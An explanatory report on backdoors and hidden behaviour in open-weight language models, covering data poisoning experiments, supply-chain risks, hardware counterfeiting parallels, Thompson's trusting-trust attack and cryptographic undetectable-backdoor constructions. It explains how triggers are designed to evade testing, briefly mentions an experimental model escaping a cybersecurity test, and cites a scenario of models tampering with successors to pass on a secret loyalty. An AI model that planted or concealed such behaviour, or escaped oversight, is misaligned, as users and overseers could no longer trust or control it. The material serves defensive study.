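# Hidden behaviour in AI model weights: whether it can be detected, or removed by fine-tuning or distillation

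## How a model reaches its users and what its weights could hide

Hidden behaviour in an AI model is anything the model does that its supplier has not disclosed and ordinary testing does not show, whether or not anyone intended it. The subject mainly concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. The Centre for Future Generations describes them in *Beyond the binary* as capturing what a model has learned.

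A company that downloads such a model has a complete copy of it but cannot read it the way an engineer reads source code. A rule such as "after 1 January, do this" has no identifiable line in the list of weights. The largest open model that a Chinese laboratory released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to a survey summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

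Much of the worry is about China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, notes that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Governments that restricted Huawei and ZTE equipment in their telephone networks now face a similar question about software. The technical questions are the same whoever trained the model: what its weights could hide, whether tests would find it, and whether further training would remove it.

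### Tokens, training and distillation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it uses its weights to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into next-token probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This loop produces all of the model's output, including poems and commands that delete files.

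A training program sets the model's weights. It takes a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). The procedure does not distinguish harmful patterns from useful ones. If nonsense reliably follows a certain phrase in the training text, the model learns to predict nonsense after that phrase.

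Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights. It usually uses far less data than the original training, so a behaviour that the new data never trigger may remain.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can start from its own weights, copying none of the teacher's and learning only from the teacher's outputs on prompts the trainer chose. In text distillation, also called sequence distillation, the student is trained only on text the teacher generated. In logit distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, typically by minimising Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Lyon" 0.02. Text distillation will almost always train the student on just "Paris", while logit distillation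 trains it on both probabilities and the tiny probabilities of every other token. Logit distillation therefore passes on much more of the teacher's behaviour, including outputs the teacher hardly ever produces.

### From training data to a finished product

Take a Qwen model, from the family that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, and follow it to a customer.

A model begins as a large collection of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can contribute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would come to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training collection. Pre-training, the long first run that teaches the model to predict this text, happens on the developer's own machines,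 so only its staff and anyone who has broken in can interfere. Post-training then uses example conversations and human ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers often buy this material from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. If the examples come from another company's model, that company is also a supplier.

Next the developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Whoever controls the account can replace the files, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI did not have this option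 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Many users run a copy of the model that a third party has fine-tuned, merged with other models, or quantized, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, identified a new layer of intermediaries that do this work. Independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks the community account Unsloth, which publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Each intermediary could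 add a behaviour of its own. Even when an intermediary is honest, quantization rounds the weights and so changes them slightly, which means a test of the original is not strictly a test of the compressed copy.

Finally, a company builds a product on the result. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Composer, the model inside the programming tool Cursor, which its makers fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. The customer may know nothing about the model's lineage (the chain of earlier models from which it was fine-tuned, merged or distilled) or its wider provenance (the record of who made it, from what data and from which earlier models). Casper and colleagues argue that such long chains make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor and harder to determine afterwards who was responsible.

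### How much depends on Chinese models

CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Hugging Face had recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion includes other platforms. The company also told Rai (*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026) that developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, roughly twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted in the same month. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 and the site had more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

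Download counts are an imprecise measure of how widely a model is used. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, note that every request for a file counts, so automated tests that fetch a small model each night inflate the total, while a firm that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one. They tracked about 1,500 mainstream language models and found 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Chinese models were also the base of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which uses a broader count that includes datasets, merges and plain re-uploads, reports a smaller Chinese-origin share of new repositories, between 43% and 51% since mid-2025, near parity with Western models.

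Measures of actual use show the same pattern. Seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla study reported in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that use a single model family.

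A buyer who chooses a domestic supplier may still get a model built on Chinese weights. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones, according to the Hugging Face survey that 华尔街见闻 summarised. In South Korea, 49.3% of 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August were adapted from Chinese ones, up from 1.2% of new releases in 2023. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes that figure to a Korean think tank.

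### Four origins of hidden behaviour

A developer can deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model, on its own initiative or on a government's instruction. The developer is the most capable adversary because it controls the data and every stage of training. Before release, it can also check that standard tests don't reveal the behaviour and that the kind of fine-tuning customers usually do doesn't remove it.

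A hacker or disloyal employee who tampers with a dataset, the training code or the finished weights works under tighter limits, because the developer must not notice. If the tampering succeeds, the developer will unknowingly give false assurances about the model.

An outsider can poison training data without breaking into a developer's systems, by publishing text where the developer is likely to collect it. Planted behaviour means any hidden behaviour that someone put into a model on purpose, whether that was an outsider who poisoned the data, an intruder, the developer, or a researcher testing a defence.

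Legal and political requirements can produce hidden behaviour that nobody planned. China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services require their output to uphold core socialist values, and developers train their models to comply. Anyone can detect a refusal to discuss a banned subject by asking about it, but the training may also change answers that no regulator had in mind, and those changes are harder to notice. Researchers have looked for such side effects even in computer code.

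Distrust of a particular supplier is directly relevant only to behaviour the developer planted deliberately. A scrupulous developer can still suffer an intrusion, and American and Chinese laboratories collect text from much the same web. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model becomes the developer of their own version, so all four origins can recur at each step of the supply chain. The weights don't show whether a behaviour was intended, so an examiner who found a harmful one would usually need evidence from outside the model to identify its origin.

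### How little poisoned data is enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker who wanted to poison a model's pre-training data had to control a fixed percentage of it, for instance 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need to insert 260 million tokens.

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published the largest test yet of this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A trigger can be a word, phrase, date or situation. In this test it was a phrase, and the behaviour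 was to produce gibberish.

The team measured gibberish by perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 over the model's normal output meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, which is about 600 times less than the 0.1% assumption would require.

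The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. Another backdoor in the experiment, planted in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, switched its output from English to German, which is more specific but still simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The largest model in the experiment was also about 200 times smaller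 than the largest open models of 2026.

A bigger gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They also put those documents straight into the training set, so their result doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. The experiment does show that a large volume of clean data doesn't protect a model by itself. The difficulty for an outsider is getting the poisoned text collected and making the behaviour last.

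### Backdoors and broad traits

A broad trait is a preference, bias or disposition that affects many answers and needs no trigger. Examples are leaning towards one country's account of a territorial dispute and slightly favouring one company's products. Much of the confusion about whether hidden behaviour can be removed comes from treating broad traits and backdoors as one problem.

The first difference between traits and backdoors is how likely a test is to run into them. If a trait shows in 1% of answers, a tester who asks the model 500 random questions has less than a 1% chance of never seeing it (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The tester still has to recognise it, and a mild slant can look like an ordinary opinion. To see a backdoor's effect, the tester has to hit the trigger. If the trigger is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possible combinations, and it could also be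 a date or a situation in the middle of a long task.

Researchers describe a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears, and its false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it appears. An attacker wants the success rate near 100% and the false trigger rate near zero, because each false trigger could expose the backdoor. Neither rate suits a broad trait, which researchers have to measure by comparing many of the model's answers with those of another model or with an outside standard.

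Fine-tuning and distillation also affect broad traits and backdoors differently. A broad trait shows up constantly on ordinary fine-tuning data, so training can counteract it if the examples contradict it. The same data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in the training directly changes how the model responds to it. Text distillation should pass on a trait more readily than a backdoor. A teacher answering ordinary prompts never displays its backdoor, so the student has nothing to imitate, but a trait may affect all the text the student learns from. These expectations follow from the training rule alone, and experiments have found exceptions.

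### Malware, foreign servers and running a model locally

People often raise two other dangers alongside hidden behaviour in weights. First, some model file formats can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a user opens the file. Virus scanners and formats that store only numbers largely deal with this. Second, prompts sent to a Chinese company's app or online service end up on its servers. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines prevents this.

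In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran an open-weight model locally to analyse malicious code, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into its systems. Hall reports that the American commercial models its staff tried first refused to analyse some of the code. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own infrastructure, which can keep incident data inside the organisation, as the security company F5 notes in an account of the episode. Running GLM 5.2 locally did not change its weights, so any behaviour the developer had trained into it would still have been there.

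Weights only produce tokens and cannot open a network connection by themselves. The software around a model, called its harness, determines whether those tokens are displayed as text or run as commands. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, sees much of the danger in the harness. Even a model run locally could send data out if it had access to files and the internet and a backdoor led it to do so. Running the model in a restricted computing environment protects against this.

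### What a defender has and lacks

The defender here is any organisation that wants to use a model it did not train. Unlike a customer of a closed service, it has the model's weights. It can run as many prompts as it can pay for, record every intermediate step of the model's calculation, fine-tune the model, or distil it into another.

It usually lacks the training data. Developers of open-weight models seldom release their data or code, as Hall notes, so it cannot search the text for poison or repeat the training and compare the results. It also lacks a clean copy, a version of the same model known to be free of the behaviour, to use as a baseline. And it does not know whether there is a trigger, or what the trigger would be.

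Researchers who plant a backdoor to study it have all of these things. They know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate before and after a remedy. A company cannot. If it fine-tunes a suspect model and then sees nothing wrong, it has learned little, because it saw nothing wrong before. A defence that depends on a clean reference model or a few known triggered examples may work very well in a paper but be of no use to the company. The company is somewhat better off if the model is derived from a public parent, because it can subtract the parent's weights from the model's and examine what the intermediary changed, although it cannot find anything that was already in the parent this way.

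## What counterfeit network equipment and other hardware cases show

Buyers of network hardware had a similar problem long before open-weight models existed, because they depended on equipment they had not built and could not fully check. Some known cases involve fakes sold for profit. In others, the product was genuine, but somebody reportedly altered it before it reached the customer, or the buyer distrusted its maker. People who compare Chinese AI models with Chinese telecoms equipment often treat these situations as the same, although they call for different checks.

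### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Operation Cisco Raider was the FBI's part of a campaign by the United States and Canada against fake Cisco routers, switches and network cards from China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Departments of Justice and Homeland Security Announce International Initiative Against Traffickers* (2008), the operation covered 15 cases and 36 search warrants, turned up about 3,500 components worth over $3.5 million at retail, and led to ten convictions. The FBI (2008) put the number of warrants at 39 in a May statement.

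The motive was fraud. One man convicted in the wider campaign imported components and Cisco labels from China in separate shipments, stuck the labels on the components and sold more than $1 million worth of them on eBay. Some fakes still reached sensitive places. An indictment in Texas alleged that two brothers had shipped counterfeits directly to the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the FBI on behalf of a retailer.

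Neither announcement mentions a backdoor, and the Justice Department described the danger as network failure. The fear of espionage came from an FBI presentation that leaked online. CRN's *Cisco Channel At Center of FBI Raid On Counterfeit Gear* reported the FBI's concern that the equipment could threaten the security of the agencies that had bought it. The Justice Department says a follow-up, Operation Network Raider, led to 30 felony convictions and more than 700 seizures.

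In May 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey sentenced Onur Aksoy to 78 months in prison for a larger scheme, which had brought in over $100 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), the scheme used at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts, and imported tens of thousands of devices. Most were older, cheaper Cisco products, some of them discarded, that Chinese counterfeiters had altered to pass as new and expensive ones. The counterfeiters often added pirated Cisco software and components that bypassed Cisco's checks on licences and hardware.

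Aksoy's customers included hospitals, schools and the military. Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters. Aksoy pleaded guilty to mail fraud and to conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods and commit mail and wire fraud. The department's detailed account of the harm describes frequent failures and no backdoor. This is weaker evidence that the devices had no backdoor than it may seem, because a prosecutor in a counterfeiting case has to prove that the goods were fake, which takes much less work than establishing what every chip in them does.

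### The F-Secure teardown

The security company F-Secure did do that work, on two switches. In autumn 2019, an IT company's Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches stopped working after a software upgrade, and the company learned that they were probably counterfeit. It asked F-Secure to find out whether they contained a backdoor. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how F-Secure investigated.

For comparison, the team obtained a genuine switch from an authorised distributor and official copies of the software from Cisco. It copied the main software from the counterfeit that still worked and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. The hash matched Cisco's, so the stored software was genuine. The team then removed the memory chips and compared the bootloaders, the small programs that start the switch, with official versions. One bootloader contained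 extra code.

The counterfeiters had hidden that code under several layers of disguise. It contained a routine that altered Cisco's software after it had loaded, so that the checks for genuine hardware always passed. This switch also contained a small added circuit that defeated another check by changing data on its way to the security processor. Apart from those changes, the data was identical to the genuine switch's.

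Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a backdoor. The evidence is weaker for the second switch, in which an unmarked chip had replaced the original memory. The chip's contents appeared to be encrypted, and the team could not analyse them.

The second switch had a redesigned circuit board, which suggested that the counterfeiters had either obtained Cisco's design files or made a costly effort to reconstruct them. They used hidden code and expensive engineering to sell cheap switches at a high price, although both would normally make an investigator suspect a spy agency. In Channel Futures' *Counterfeit Cisco Switches Investigation Finds Security Posture Weakened*, F-Secure adds that motivated attackers use the same approach to plant real backdoors.

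### Intercepted routers and the Supermicro story

The best-known account of backdoors in Cisco equipment comes from Edward Snowden's documents, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. They describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting genuine network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing surveillance implants, resealing the boxes and sending them on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco carton. Cisco said it had not taken part, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.

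In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and expanded on it in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the story is weak evidence.

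### Huawei, ZTE and the argument about AI models

Huawei and ZTE sold genuine equipment under their own names. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it. Congress later agreed to pay for its removal. The Federal Communications Commission's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, and did not authorise the commission to borrow the other $3.08 billion until December 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported that carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete by June 2026, up from 13 six months earlier. Carriers blamed delays on the funding gap, supply problems, labour shortages and the weather.

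The United States made this decision without publicly identifying a backdoor. In 2020, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could access networks through interfaces meant for police, but they released no technical evidence, and Huawei denied the claim. A dedicated British centre examined Huawei's source code. In 2019, its oversight board reported serious defects, which the National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute to Chinese state interference.

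In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that applies this history to AI models. In the pattern it describes, a foreign product arrives at a price American competitors can't match, solves real problems and spreads. By the time Washington responds, the product is so deeply embedded that removing it takes years. The committees consider models a harder case than radios on a tower, which stay where the carrier put them, because a developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

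*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, adds that software written with a model stays in service after the model is no longer used. Booz Allen expects such code to be untraceable and says that reversing reliance on Chinese models now would be "orders of magnitude cheaper" than repairing the damage later, but it estimates neither cost. It concedes that it has no proof that anyone deliberately introduced the flaws it found in code from Chinese models. It also has a commercial interest, because it has invested in tools for testing foreign models.

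The strongest version of the argument does not depend on anyone having found a backdoor. If nobody can reliably find one, a government has to decide based on who controls the supplier, and deciding before the product has spread costs less. The Huawei removal is good evidence that delay is expensive, but it provides little evidence about whether Chinese models contain anything hidden.

### Thompson's compiler attack

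A closer technical parallel comes from software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, and an earlier version of the same compiler often translates it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this to hide a backdoor that appeared in no source code at all. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in three stages:

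1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises Unix's login program and makes it accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see this.
2. Add a second change that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes whenever the compiler translates itself.
3. Translate this source once, install the result as the official compiler and delete both changes from the source.

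The source is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both changes back whenever it builds a new compiler. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte at each rebuild. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, perhaps without ever realising it was an attack.

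A trusting-trust attack can work without tampering with the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates an attack that altered a small utility used to process programs after compilation and persisted when a real Linux distribution was rebuilt.

*Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (Sutter, 2025) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier applying the idea to AI. Schneier argues that fine-tuning preserves backdoors and that each training phase adds to earlier compromises. The parallel is loose, because Thompson's compiler actively rewrote its successor, while a backdoor survives fine-tuning only if the new training does not remove it.

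AI systems that help to build their successors would be a closer match. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario by Davidson (2026) in which models automate AI research and tamper with training so that later models have the same secret loyalty. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) used poisoned benchmarks to attack existing coding agents that write new versions of themselves. The attack was workable for only some combinations of model, benchmark and vulnerability.

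### Wheeler's reply

For two decades many people believed that there was no practical defence against Thompson's attack. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to check the first. Wheeler's 2005 conference paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* worked out the method and demonstrated it.

A is the suspect compiler's binary, and s is that compiler's published source. T is a second compiler, preferably of unrelated origin, and c(s, X) is the binary produced when compiler X compiles s.

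1. Translate s with A and check that c(s, A) is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself exactly. A malicious compiler can pass this test.
2. Translate s with T to get c(s, T). This binary will normally differ from A, because T writes machine code in its own way, but it should behave exactly as s specifies.
3. Use c(s, T) to translate s again, giving c(s, c(s, T)), and compare the result with A bit for bit.

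If s describes A, then A and c(s, T) are two versions of the same program. They must produce the same output from the same input, so the third step recreates A. If A contains Thompson's attack, the third step produces something different, because A did not run in the second or third steps and so could not reinsert the attack. T can contain backdoors too, as long as none of them affects this translation. An attacker would therefore have to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

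Wheeler first applied the check to a small C compiler. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and tests on GCC, a large industrial compiler, and on a deliberately corrupted compiler. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source itself contains a backdoor, the binary will still match, and a person has to read the source to find it.

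### What an equivalent check for a model would need

For a model, the source would be the training data, the code and the settings. The compiler would be the training run, and the binary would be the weights. An auditor would repeat the training on independent machines and compare the two sets of weights.

Few developers publish what this requires, and even if they did, the weights would rarely match. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training spreads an enormous number of such sums over many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that even two repetitions of the same training steps would gradually diverge.

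An auditor could accept weights that match only approximately, but would then have to show that the remaining differences are harmless. Wheeler calls this extremely difficult even for compilers when an adversary is involved. For weights, it amounts to the original problem of finding a backdoor.

*OPEN-1B: A Fully Auditable Training Run* (2026) removes the drift. Its developers fixed the order of all operations whose order normally varies, so anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the published result. They released the data, code and every intermediate version of the model. The replay also works on other types of hardware, which gives some of the independence that Wheeler gets from a second compiler.

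Spot checks would not be enough to catch a careful intruder. If someone had replaced the weights at one step out of 100,000, an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have a 1% chance of checking that step. Replaying every step means repeating all the computation of the original run. That may be feasible for a model with about a billion weights, as this one's name suggests it has, but the largest open models have more than two thousand times as many.

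Some methods take less computation and don't require an exact match. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a developer to convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One relies on a model fitting examples unusually well for a short time after training on them, which helps the verifier detect whether a given example was used. The methods caught every attack then known from earlier research on the problem. *OPEN-1B* nevertheless argues that such techniques do not rule out undisclosed data and backdoors. The techniques also need the developer's cooperation, so a company that has only downloaded the weights can't use them.

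Even a perfect match would establish less for a model than for a compiler. It would prove that the published data produced the weights, but that data could contain the poison. A skilled programmer can read a compiler's source, but nobody can read 260 billion tokens to find 250 poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues. Exact replay would expose an intruder who altered the weights during training. If the poison was in the published data, whether the developer put it there or collected it from an outsider's web pages, replay would only give investigators a fixed body of text to search.

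The software that runs the model needs checking too. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes work in which a compiler inserted a backdoor into a machine-learning model while preparing it to run, so a deployed model can have a backdoor even if its original weights had none.

### Where the hardware comparison holds and where it fails

F-Secure could use Cisco's software and a genuine switch as trusted references when examining the counterfeits, because Cisco was also a victim. A buyer who distrusts Huawei or Alibaba can't use that company's own copy in the same way. Altered copies of a model from intermediaries are more like the counterfeit switches or the intercepted routers. If a site claims to offer Alibaba's exact file, comparing its hash with one obtained from Alibaba shows within seconds whether it is. A quantized or fine-tuned copy will fail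 that test even if it was made honestly, and working out what the differences do is harder.

**Inspection.** Wheeler notes that it is hard to check whether two chips are equal, and that chip designers may have no legal right to know what is supposed to be on the chip. Comparing two model files is easy, and no part of an open-weight model is sealed or encrypted like the chip in F-Secure's second switch. But investigators can't read a model's weights the way F-Secure read the added code, which it could follow well enough to see that the code only bypassed checks. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) draws the same contrast with Thompson's compiler, where an analyst can find malicious instructions in the binary. In a code-writing model, the behaviour is spread through the weights and its results can pass for ordinary mistakes.

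The House committees are right that a renamed model is harder to trace than a radio. But copying also helps the defender. The NSA could reportedly alter a single shipment, so finding a clean router in one office didn't show that the next office's router was clean. A developer that publishes weights gives everyone the same file, so if one researcher finds a backdoor, every exact copy is known to have it. To harm one target, the developer must put the backdoor in all the copies and rely on a trigger that only the target will meet.

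Network equipment needs software updates and often maintenance from its maker, so a supplier that is honest today could add a backdoor next year. Model weights on a customer's own machine change only if the customer changes them, so any backdoor must already be there when they are downloaded, and the customer can spend as long as it likes looking for it. A customer takes the same risk again with each new release it downloads.

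Most of the delays in the Huawei replacement programme involved money, equipment, workers or weather. To replace a model, a company changes a file or a supplier, then retests its product and repeats any fine-tuning. The House committees say this "can take months of work", compared with years for the telecoms equipment. Finding every product that contains the model, and any code it wrote that is still in use, costs the most. A company can reduce that cost by starting to record which models it uses, and where, before anyone finds a problem.

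## What theory says about finding and removing a backdoor

A backdoor that responds to three particular tokens in a row is almost impossible to find by guessing. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ ordered combinations, and a tester who tries a million of them at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the right one. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 runs of three, so a million such prompts raise the chance to about one in a million.

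A looser trigger is much easier to hit. If the backdoor responds whenever the three tokens appear anywhere in the prompt, in any order, each random 1,000-token prompt has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three. A million prompts would then include at least one hit about 63% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the attacker requires a fourth token. The backdoor would still have to work in the middle of random text, and the tester would have to recognise the result.

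A tester who has the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a suspicious output, then search for changes that raise it. The weights may also reveal the trigger directly. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary without running the model. However, a similar approach in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) found nothing in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. These results concern particular backdoors, but theorists have asked whether an attacker could design one that no practical method would find.

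### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues formalized the question of whether a backdoor can be detected. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

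Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a model h. The malicious one produces a model h̃ and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell which procedure a model came from:

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here A outputs 1 when it flags a model as suspicious, and n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of an encryption key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. An efficient test that flags 30% of backdoored models must therefore also flag almost exactly 30% of clean ones, which makes it useless.

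Undetectability has two main versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs, like a company that uses a model through an online service. In the white-box version, the tester also has every weight, like a company that has downloaded an open-weight model. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a tester with the weights can still run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

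### A backdoor that no amount of querying can find

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a model with an added signature check. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise, the answer is unchanged.

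A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find a single input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The result applies to any model and any training procedure, so testers who query a model through an online service could not rule out such a backdoor, however many queries they made.

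Seeing the backdoor in use would not help much either. An investigator who finds a three-token trigger in a log can use it on any prompt, but the signature in a signed input works only for that input, and the investigator cannot make another signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

If the tester had the weights, they still could not produce a working trigger, but they might notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide. The black-box theorem therefore does not rule out that someone with the weights could find the check and remove it.

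### A backdoor that inspecting the weights cannot find

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the final layer. The finished model gives a yes-or-no answer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

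The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and the wᵢ are trained. A malicious trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Moving any input by the secret vector shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of each term and therefore of the answer.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption standards depend on them. The paper gives a similar construction for another kind of one-hidden-layer network, which assumes that a different problem is hard.

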